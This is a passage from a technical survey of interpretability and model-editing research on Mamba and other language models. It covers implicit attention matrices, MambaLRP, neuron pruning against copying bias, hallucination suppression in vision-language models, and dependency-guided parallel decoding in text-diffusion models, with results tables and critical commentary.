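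The proof also represents each token as a single number and omits the step that computes Ā and B̄ from Mamba's underlying parameters. A real transformer has many heads and layers and much larger representations. The theorem therefore doesn't show that Mamba models can do more than transformers. It also doesn't show that training would find the solutions in the proof.

### Including the rest of the Mamba block

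The matrix α̃ describes only the memory layer. Before that layer, a full Mamba block blends each token with its recent neighbours (a convolution) and applies the SiLU activation function. After it, the block multiplies the output by a gate, a set of numbers also computed from the block's input. Zimerman, Ali and Wolf (2024) combined all these steps into one matrix in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, which appeared at ICLR 2025 with Zimerman as first author.

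They wrote each step as a matrix and multiplied them:

H = W′ α̃ Z M

M performs the convolution. SiLU multiplies a number by its own sigmoid, a value between 0 and 1, so Z holds those sigmoids on its diagonal. W′ holds the gate values on its diagonal. For Mamba-2, another diagonal matrix represents a normalisation step.

The same approach works for other models that process text through a running memory. Griffin, from Google DeepMind, has a different memory rule from Mamba but a similar convolution and gate. RWKV keeps a weighted average of earlier tokens, in which a token's weight fades over time. Wolf and colleagues also rewrote this average as a matrix, leaving out one small step that mixes in the previous token's value. They covered RetNet and HGRN in an appendix.

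The new matrix improved almost every result. The table gives percentages for small image models. In the rows for removing the most relevant pixels first, lower is better.

| Method and test | Transformer | Mamba, α̃ only | Mamba, whole block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout, pixel accuracy | 66.84 | 71.01 | 76.40 |
| Attribution, pixel accuracy | 79.26 | 74.72 | 79.60 |
| Rollout, most relevant first | 20.59 | 18.81 | 12.83 |
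| Attribution, most relevant first | 15.35 | 16.62 | 11.35 |
| Rollout, least relevant first | 43.53 | 41.86 | 50.04 |
| Attribution, least relevant first | 48.09 | 39.63 | 51.31 |

On ARC-Easy, the pruning error fell by 10 percent for the smaller language model and 13 percent for the larger one. Leaving out the convolution lowered pixel accuracy the most, from 79.60 to 70.01 percent, while leaving out SiLU lowered it by only 0.28 points.

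Wolf and colleagues also repeated the AMPLIFY experiment to compare the new matrix with the first version. For the 1.3B model, the new matrix added three points on sarcasm and about one point on each of the other two tasks. For the 2.8B model, it added two points on sarcasm and made almost no difference on the other tasks. Most of the improvement over ordinary prompts had already come with the first version.

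### The objection from Berlin

Three of Ali's co-authors on the 2022 paper, Montavon, Müller and Eberle, took a different approach in *MambaLRP* (2024), whose first author, Farnoush Rezaei Jafari, later led the work on RelP. They objected that attention-based explanations are often unreliable, because a token can have a high attention score without mattering to the output. They proposed following the conservation principle of the 2022 paper instead.

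They looked for the places where Gradient × Input fails to conserve relevance in Mamba, and found three:

- **SiLU.** The function multiplies x by its sigmoid, so x enters twice. MambaLRP treats the sigmoid as a constant.
- **The memory layer.** Ā, B̄ and C all depend on the input. MambaLRP treats them as constants too.
- **The gate.** Multiplying two values doubles the relevance. MambaLRP gives half to each, so if 2 × 3 = 6, each factor receives 3.

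A programmer can make all three changes with the detach technique. MambaLRP also keeps the 2022 rule for normalisation.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues removed inputs in both orders and measured the area between the two curves, where higher is better:

| Model and task | Rollout | Mamba-Attribution | MambaLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Mamba, ImageNet | 2.427 | 2.676 | 4.715 |
| Mamba 130M, film reviews | 0.657 | 1.190 | 1.978 |
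| Mamba 2.8B, film reviews | 0.452 | 0.341 | 1.157 |
| Mamba 2.8B, medical biographies | 2.241 | 5.326 | 7.083 |

The rule for the memory layer was essential, because the ImageNet score fell to 0.144 without it. In one photograph, MambaLRP also revealed that the classifier relied on a Chinese watermark, which the other methods missed or only partly showed.

These margins are large, but the comparison has limits. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used the original code for images, but no code was available for language models, so they wrote their own version of Ali's methods for those. They also tested only the α̃ version. The whole-block matrix did much better than that version in Wolf and colleagues' own tests, but neither group compared it with MambaLRP.

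In the ACL paper, Ali and colleagues answered the charge of unfaithfulness with a segmentation test, in which Mamba-Attribution labelled 74.72 percent of pixels correctly and an LRP-based method 71.19 percent. This is a weak reply, because a map scores well for covering the object even when the model relied on something else, and would lose points for correctly highlighting the watermark.

Despite the dispute, both methods treat the memory layer as the same weighted sum, y = α̃x, which is exact once MambaLRP holds Ā, B̄ and C constant. MambaLRP then follows the actual values through every channel and layer, whereas rollout averages the weights over channels and ignores the size of the inputs. Ali and colleagues cite the 2019 paper *Attention is not Explanation* and defend attention matrices as material for explanation methods. The perturbation results suggest that averaging these matrices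 loses information that matters to the output.

### Later tests and uses

Pitorro and Treviso (2025) found a different ranking in *LaTIM*, where they trained small Mamba models to copy a sequence, so that each output token had one correct source. They measured how well each method picked out that source. On the original Mamba, Mamba-Attribution scored .83 for the area under the curve and MambaLRP scored .40, where random guessing gives about .5. On a stricter measure, the share of correct tokens among the top-ranked ones, the two methods scored almost the same, at .19 and .20.

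Pitorro and Treviso's own method, LaTIM, also starts from the hidden attention matrix. It computes the whole vector that each earlier token contributes to an output before reducing it to a score. This raised the area to as much as .88 on Mamba and .98 on Mamba-2, where Mamba-Attribution scored .79. To separate the tokens' contributions, LaTIM has to treat SiLU as if it could be applied to each part of a sum separately, which is only approximately true. Pitorro and Treviso removed this error by retraining a model without that SiLU step.

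In *Mamba Knockout*, Endy and colleagues, also at Tel Aviv, set chosen entries of the matrix α̃ to zero across nine consecutive layers and checked whether the model could still complete 672 factual statements, such as "Beats Music is owned by". Cutting the link from the subject ("Beats Music") to the last token in the later middle layers sharply reduced the probability of the correct answer in both Mamba and the transformer GPT-2. Nearly all of this effect came from channels whose memory fades slowly.

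Unlike GPT-2, which relied on the words for the relation ("is owned by") in its earliest layers, the Mamba models relied on them only in later layers. In the original Mamba, cutting the last token's link to itself in the final nine layers raised the probability of the correct answer to nearly 1, which Endy and colleagues could not explain.

This is the best evidence that the hidden matrix describes something real in the model, because changing its entries changes the model's answers in a largely interpretable way. It doesn't show whether heatmaps built from the matrix are faithful, since they also depend on how a method combines channels and layers.

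Biologists have also used the matrices. In *Evaluating protein binding interfaces with PUMBA*, Shirali and Narasimhan (2025) built a Vision Mamba model to assess whether a predicted fit between two proteins is realistic. It replaced a transformer whose attention maps users could inspect, and they used Ali's method so that users could still inspect such maps. The maps indicate which surface regions and properties, such as charge or shape, the model relies on most.

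Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, compared heatmaps with recordings of where people looked. They used MambaLRP for Vision Mamba, so the study doesn't test Ali's own tools. On chest X-rays, the maps overlapped strongly with a radiologist's gaze (0.82 out of 1), but the correlation was −0.01. Stefani and colleagues concluded that the maps showed the right region but not how much each part of it mattered. A map spread thinly over the whole X-ray could produce similar figures if the radiologist's gaze also ranged widely. On photographs of birds and faces, the maps agreed weakly with human gaze.

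The gaze study also describes MambaLRP as holding the gate constant, whereas Rezaei Jafari and colleagues split the relevance in half. In the 2024 ImageNet test, holding the gate constant scored 3.592 and splitting the relevance scored 4.715, so the gaze study may understate MambaLRP's performance.

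## Correcting and speeding up models, 2024 to 2026

The methods described so far explain a model without changing it. From October 2024, Ali and his co-authors also used attribution scores to decide which parts of a trained model to switch off. Later papers alter models to reduce false image captions, or speed up text generation.

### Copying neurons

A language model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Given "Dolphin → 2, Beautiful → 5, Octopus →", it should work out that the numbers count vowels and answer 3. Small models often answer 2 or 5 instead. In *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning*, Ali, Wolf and Titov (2024) used the term "copying bias" for wrong answers that match one of the answers in the prompt. Ali did this work while visiting the University of Edinburgh. Ali, Wolf and Titov (2026) published a longer version, with more tests,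 in the Findings of EACL, a language-processing conference.

They suspected that a small group of neurons, the individual units in a model's layers, causes such errors in many tasks. To find these neurons, they wrote 400 vowel-counting prompts with two examples each. The right answer to a prompt never matched the answer in either example. They used 300 of the prompts to score the neurons and the other 100 to decide how many to remove.

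The scores come from Integrated Gradients, an attribution method from 2017. Gradient × Input uses the slope at a single point, which misleads when the slope changes. If f = x² and x = 3, the slope is 6, so the score is 3 × 6 = 18, although the output is 9. Integrated Gradients averages the slope from 0 to 3. The average is 3, so the score is 3 × 3 = 9, which matches the output.

Ali and colleagues applied the method to a neuron's weights w instead of an input:

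score = w · ∫₀¹ ∂G(αw)/∂w dα

G is the gap between the probability of the answers in the prompt and the probability of the right answer. α scales the neuron from zero to full strength in 20 steps. If the gap is 0.1 with the neuron off and 0.4 with it on, the neuron scores 0.3. The scoring used only prompts on which the model had copied, so a wider gap usually means more copying.

They averaged each neuron's scores over the prompts and set the weights of the top-scoring neurons in a single layer to zero. They tried every layer and every percentage of neurons from 1 to 10, and kept the setting with which the model counted vowels best on the 100 spare prompts. Across ten small models, this removed between 3 and 8 percent of one layer's neurons. They then tested the pruned models on 18 other tasks. The table gives the share of correct answers for a few of these tasks.

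| Model | Task | Examples in prompt | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | Change to lowercase | 2 | .24 | .83 |
| GPT-2 Small | Next letter | 2 | .17 | .55 |
| Bloom 1.1B | Past tense | 2 | .65 | .72 |
| OPT 2.7B | Capital of a country | 2 | .40 | .45 |
| GPT-2 Small | Capital of a country | 2 | .22 | .22 |
| Bloom 560M | Continent of a place | 4 | .66 | .63 |

Pruning improved most results, including those for two small Mamba models. Tasks with letters gained the most and factual tasks the least, which makes sense if pruning can prevent a bad guess but can't add a fact the model lacks. The gains shrank as the number of examples rose toward 64.

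Larger models gained less, although the study tested none above 8 billion parameters. On ICLEval, a benchmark for learning from examples, Llama 3 8B improved by at most three points in any of six categories. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 12 percent, the largest increase of any model tested. For most of the others, the increase was below 2 percent. Llama 3 8B's scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, barely changed.

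### Whether these neurons cause copying

Copying is common, but the definition somewhat overstates how common, because a wrong guess can match an example by chance. The vowel counts ran from 1 to 8, so a model guessing evenly among the seven wrong counts would match one of two examples 29 percent of the time. In the nine models that Ali and colleagues checked, 38 to 78 percent of errors matched. With a single example, the chance rate would be 14 percent, but more than 75 percent of errors matched in eight of the nine models.

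Ali and colleagues ran several controls. They removed the same number of neurons at random, and they also scored neurons by their effect on the model's top answer, whatever it was, instead of on the gap. These are the results for changing a letter to uppercase after one example:

| Neurons removed | OPT 350M | GPT-2 Small | Bloom 560M |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | .24 | .24 | .76 |
| Copying neurons | .51 | .53 | .81 |
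| Copying neurons, scores not rescaled | .37 | .45 | .78 |
| Neurons behind the top answer | .30 | .37 | .77 |
| Random | .23 | .34 | .76 |

The choice of neurons matters, although pruning random neurons also raised GPT-2 Small's score by ten points. On antonyms with two examples, removing the neurons behind GPT-2 Small's top answer worked exactly as well as removing its copying neurons.

The row on rescaling is harder to reconcile with the explanation. Before averaging, Ali and colleagues rescaled each neuron's scores so that its lowest score on any prompt became 0 and its highest became 1. As printed in the 2026 paper, the formula discards the size of the effect. A neuron with scores of 1, 9 and 10 gets the same rescaled scores as one with 0.01, 0.09 and 0.10. Yet this version worked better than the one that kept the sizes, so the best-performing selection does not simply pick the neurons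 that contribute most to copying.

Other tests support a general mechanism. Scoring the neurons on antonyms, or on matching people to languages, also produced gains across tasks. Ali and colleagues didn't report whether scoring on different tasks identified the same neurons, which would have been a more direct test. Fine-tuning the models on vowel counting didn't improve their performance on the language tasks, so practice at counting vowels doesn't explain the gains.

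Removing the neurons did little or no harm to tasks that require copying, as it should have if the neurons simply copied text. Llama 3 8B became slightly better at ICLEval's exact-copying tasks, and a Llama 3.1 model's average score for retrieving facts from long texts fell only from 98.4 to 98.2 percent. Pruning also left the model's induction heads intact. These are a known copying mechanism in which attention finds an earlier occurrence of a token and repeats what followed it. Ali and colleagues conclude that the neurons make the model more likely to copy when it is uncertain, and that ordinary copying relies on other parts of the model.

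The results fit that account. On an object-counting task with four examples, pruning reduced copies from 24 to 15 percent of Llama 3 8B's errors. Better scores alone would not establish the account, because they show only that the model does better without these neurons, which could do other jobs besides copying.

### Neurons behind confident answers

*Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models*, a July 2025 paper by Ali, Shahar Katz and colleagues, shifts the focus from copying to neurons that drive the model's most confident answer, right or wrong. Ali and his colleagues hypothesize that some of these neurons carry habits that suited one dataset but do harm on another.

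This is nearly the same scoring rule that had done worse as a control in the copying paper, but the procedure is different. Ali and colleagues scored the neurons on ten examples from the task they wanted to improve, rather than finding them on a made-up task and testing them elsewhere. They then tried removing the top 5 to 40 percent in each layer and kept the setting with the highest accuracy. This search requires correct answers, although the scoring does not.

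They tested four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice tasks. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Task | Unpruned | Random pruning | Targeted pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | BoolQ, yes-or-no questions | 70.52 | 70.51 | 78.12 |
| Llama 2 7B | Balanced COPA, cause and effect | 70.80 | 66.00 | 74.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU, knowledge | 63.54 | 63.54 | 66.78 |
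| Mistral 7B | SST-2, film reviews | 87.95 | 87.93 | 92.43 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | SST-5, film reviews in five grades | 42.53 | 42.53 | 52.85 |

Pruning raised accuracy for every model on all of these English tasks. Full fine-tuning on thousands of examples still did much better where the model had the most room to improve. On a test of judging whether one sentence follows from another, fine-tuning raised Llama 2's accuracy from 63.11 to 90.07 percent, while pruning raised it to 63.78. In other languages, rival methods that used more data sometimes beat pruning on Llama 2 by a wide margin, such as 63.60 to 55.40 percent in Indonesian.

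Ten examples are very few for a search over 256 settings (32 layers times eight percentages). Accuracy on ten examples can take only eleven values, so many settings must tie. In one SST-2 search, choosing the best layer raised the number of correct answers from eight to ten. The improvement still carried over to the test set, where the error rate fell from 11.13 to 6.46 percent. On BoolQ, five random draws of examples gave similar results, with a standard deviation of 0.65 points.

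A fair comparison would also choose the best of 256 settings for random pruning. Ali and colleagues don't describe doing this, so the random control is weaker than it looks.

In another experiment, Ali and colleagues scored neurons using only examples that Llama 3.1 had answered correctly, or only examples it had answered wrongly. The correct examples worked better, although the wrong ones should have revealed the targeted neurons best if those neurons caused the model's mistakes. On BoolQ, correct examples led to 85.25 percent accuracy and wrong ones to 79.81. On SST-2, wrong examples led to 87.50 percent, which is below the unpruned model's 88.87. They suggest that mistakes have many causes, while confident correct answers reveal shortcuts more reliably. That may be right, but they didn't identify a shortcut that any of the pruned neurons carried.

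The large gains on BoolQ have another possible explanation. The prompt asks whether the passage contains the answer to the question, and a model that took this literally would nearly always reply "yes". Pruning might have changed how often the model replies "yes" without removing any dataset-specific habit. Counting each answer before and after pruning would help settle this.

The printed formula changes one neuron at a time, so a score equals the effect of switching that neuron off. But Ali and colleagues scored all of Llama 3.1's 458,752 neurons of the relevant kind in 4.68 seconds per example. That is far too fast for separate runs, so the code presumably turns up many neurons together. Each score would then be a neuron's share of a joint effect, which could differ from the effect of removing that neuron alone.

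### Damping false descriptions of images

Vision-language models answer questions about pictures and write captions for them, and they sometimes describe objects that aren't there. For example, the model LLaVA-1.5 listed apples, oranges, a banana and grapes when given a picture of a few cut-open mangosteens. Ali, Zoabi and Wolf (2025), in *Suppressing VLM Hallucinations with Spectral Representation Filtering*, tried to reduce such errors by weakening certain directions in the model's internal representations.

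They started from a collection of images that each have a truthful caption and a hallucinated one. For each image, they ran both captions through the model, averaged each caption's internal numbers over its tokens, and subtracted the truthful average from the hallucinated one. This gives a difference vector dᵢ per image, and they combined the N vectors into one matrix:

Σ = (1/N) Σᵢ dᵢdᵢᵀ

The eigenvectors of this matrix are the directions in which the two kinds of caption differ, and each eigenvalue λ measures how strongly they differ there. A few directions accounted for much of the difference. The method multiplies the model's output in each direction by

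1 / (1 + αλ)

where α sets the strength. With α = 9/λ₁, the strongest direction keeps 10 percent of its size, and a direction with a hundredth of its variance keeps about 92 percent. The correction goes into the weights of layers 16 to 32 in advance, so the model runs as fast as before. An earlier method, Nullu, removes the strongest directions completely.

The table gives the percentage of captions that mention at least one object that isn't in the photograph, measured on 500 photographs with ordinary word-by-word generation. Lower percentages are better.

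| Model | Unmodified | Nullu | Spectral filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 19.46 | 19.99 | 15.46 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 28.06 | 25.66 | 17.80 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 20.60 | 16.39 | 15.40 |

A model could lower this figure by mentioning fewer objects. But on a separate set of 24 images, GPT-4 rated MiniGPT-4's answers as more accurate and more detailed after filtering, with the detail score rising from 3.58 to 4.82 out of 10.

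When the models had to say whether a given object was in a picture, some improved much more than others. In a test where the absent objects were common ones, mPLUG-Owl2 rose from 71.33 to 79.53 percent, while MiniGPT-4 rose from 50.40 to 52.73, still close to guessing. On A-OKVQA, a set of questions that require reasoning about a picture, LLaVA-1.5 rose from 72.49 to 75.46 percent, compared with 75.02 for Nullu.

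Ali and colleagues present the 10 percent rule as a way to set α without looking at benchmark results. But in their experiments they used α = 70 for captions and descriptions and α = 6 for the two question benchmarks. A rule that depends only on the model's eigenvalues can't give two values for the same model. If 70 leaves the strongest direction with 10 percent, 6 leaves it with 56 percent, which is a much milder correction.

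Their explanation of why the method works is also less well supported than the caption results. They attribute hallucinations to the deeper layers, but on A-OKVQA correcting only layers 24 to 32 gave no improvement, and correcting layers 8 to 16 did slightly better. They also say the covariance matrix captures information that a singular value decomposition of the same differences misses. But the two calculations give identical directions, so the small gap between their results (75.46 and 75.28 percent) must come from how each version weights those directions. The directions may partly reflect differences in length or wording between the two sets of captions.

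All three models date from 2023, two years before the paper. Ali and colleagues didn't test whether newer models' false descriptions are also concentrated in a few directions.

### Filling several blanks at once

Ali co-wrote an April 2026 paper on speeding up text-diffusion models. Most language models write one token at a time. A text-diffusion model starts with a row of blanks and can fill in several at each step, but it chooses each token independently of the others it fills in at that step. Given "1 + □ = □", it could put 2 in the first blank and 5 in the second, each plausible on its own, and produce the false equation "1 + 2 = 5".

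*Dependency-Guided Parallel Decoding in Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (Ringel, Ali and Romano, 2026) introduces DEMASK, a small add-on trained to estimate how much filling one blank would change the model's probabilities for another. At each step, DEMASK uses these estimates of dependence to choose which blanks to fill together. It takes the leftmost blank, then adds others the model is confident about, starting with the least dependent, until their total dependence reaches a limit.

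Ringel and colleagues proved that this limit also bounds the error from filling the blanks together. The proof requires exact dependence values and assumes that the combined influence of several blanks on another never exceeds the sum of their separate influences. In their tests, that assumption failed in fewer than 6 percent of cases.

On the model Dream-7B, DEMASK was 1.7 to 2.2 times as fast as the standard method of filling one blank at a time. Its average accuracy on three benchmarks was 53.3 percent, compared with 51.8 percent for the standard method. Filling single blanks from left to right reached 53.0 percent, so most of the gain may come from the order of filling. Preparing the training data took three and a half hours on eight H200 processors, and training took another hour and a half. A different text-diffusion model would need its own add-on.
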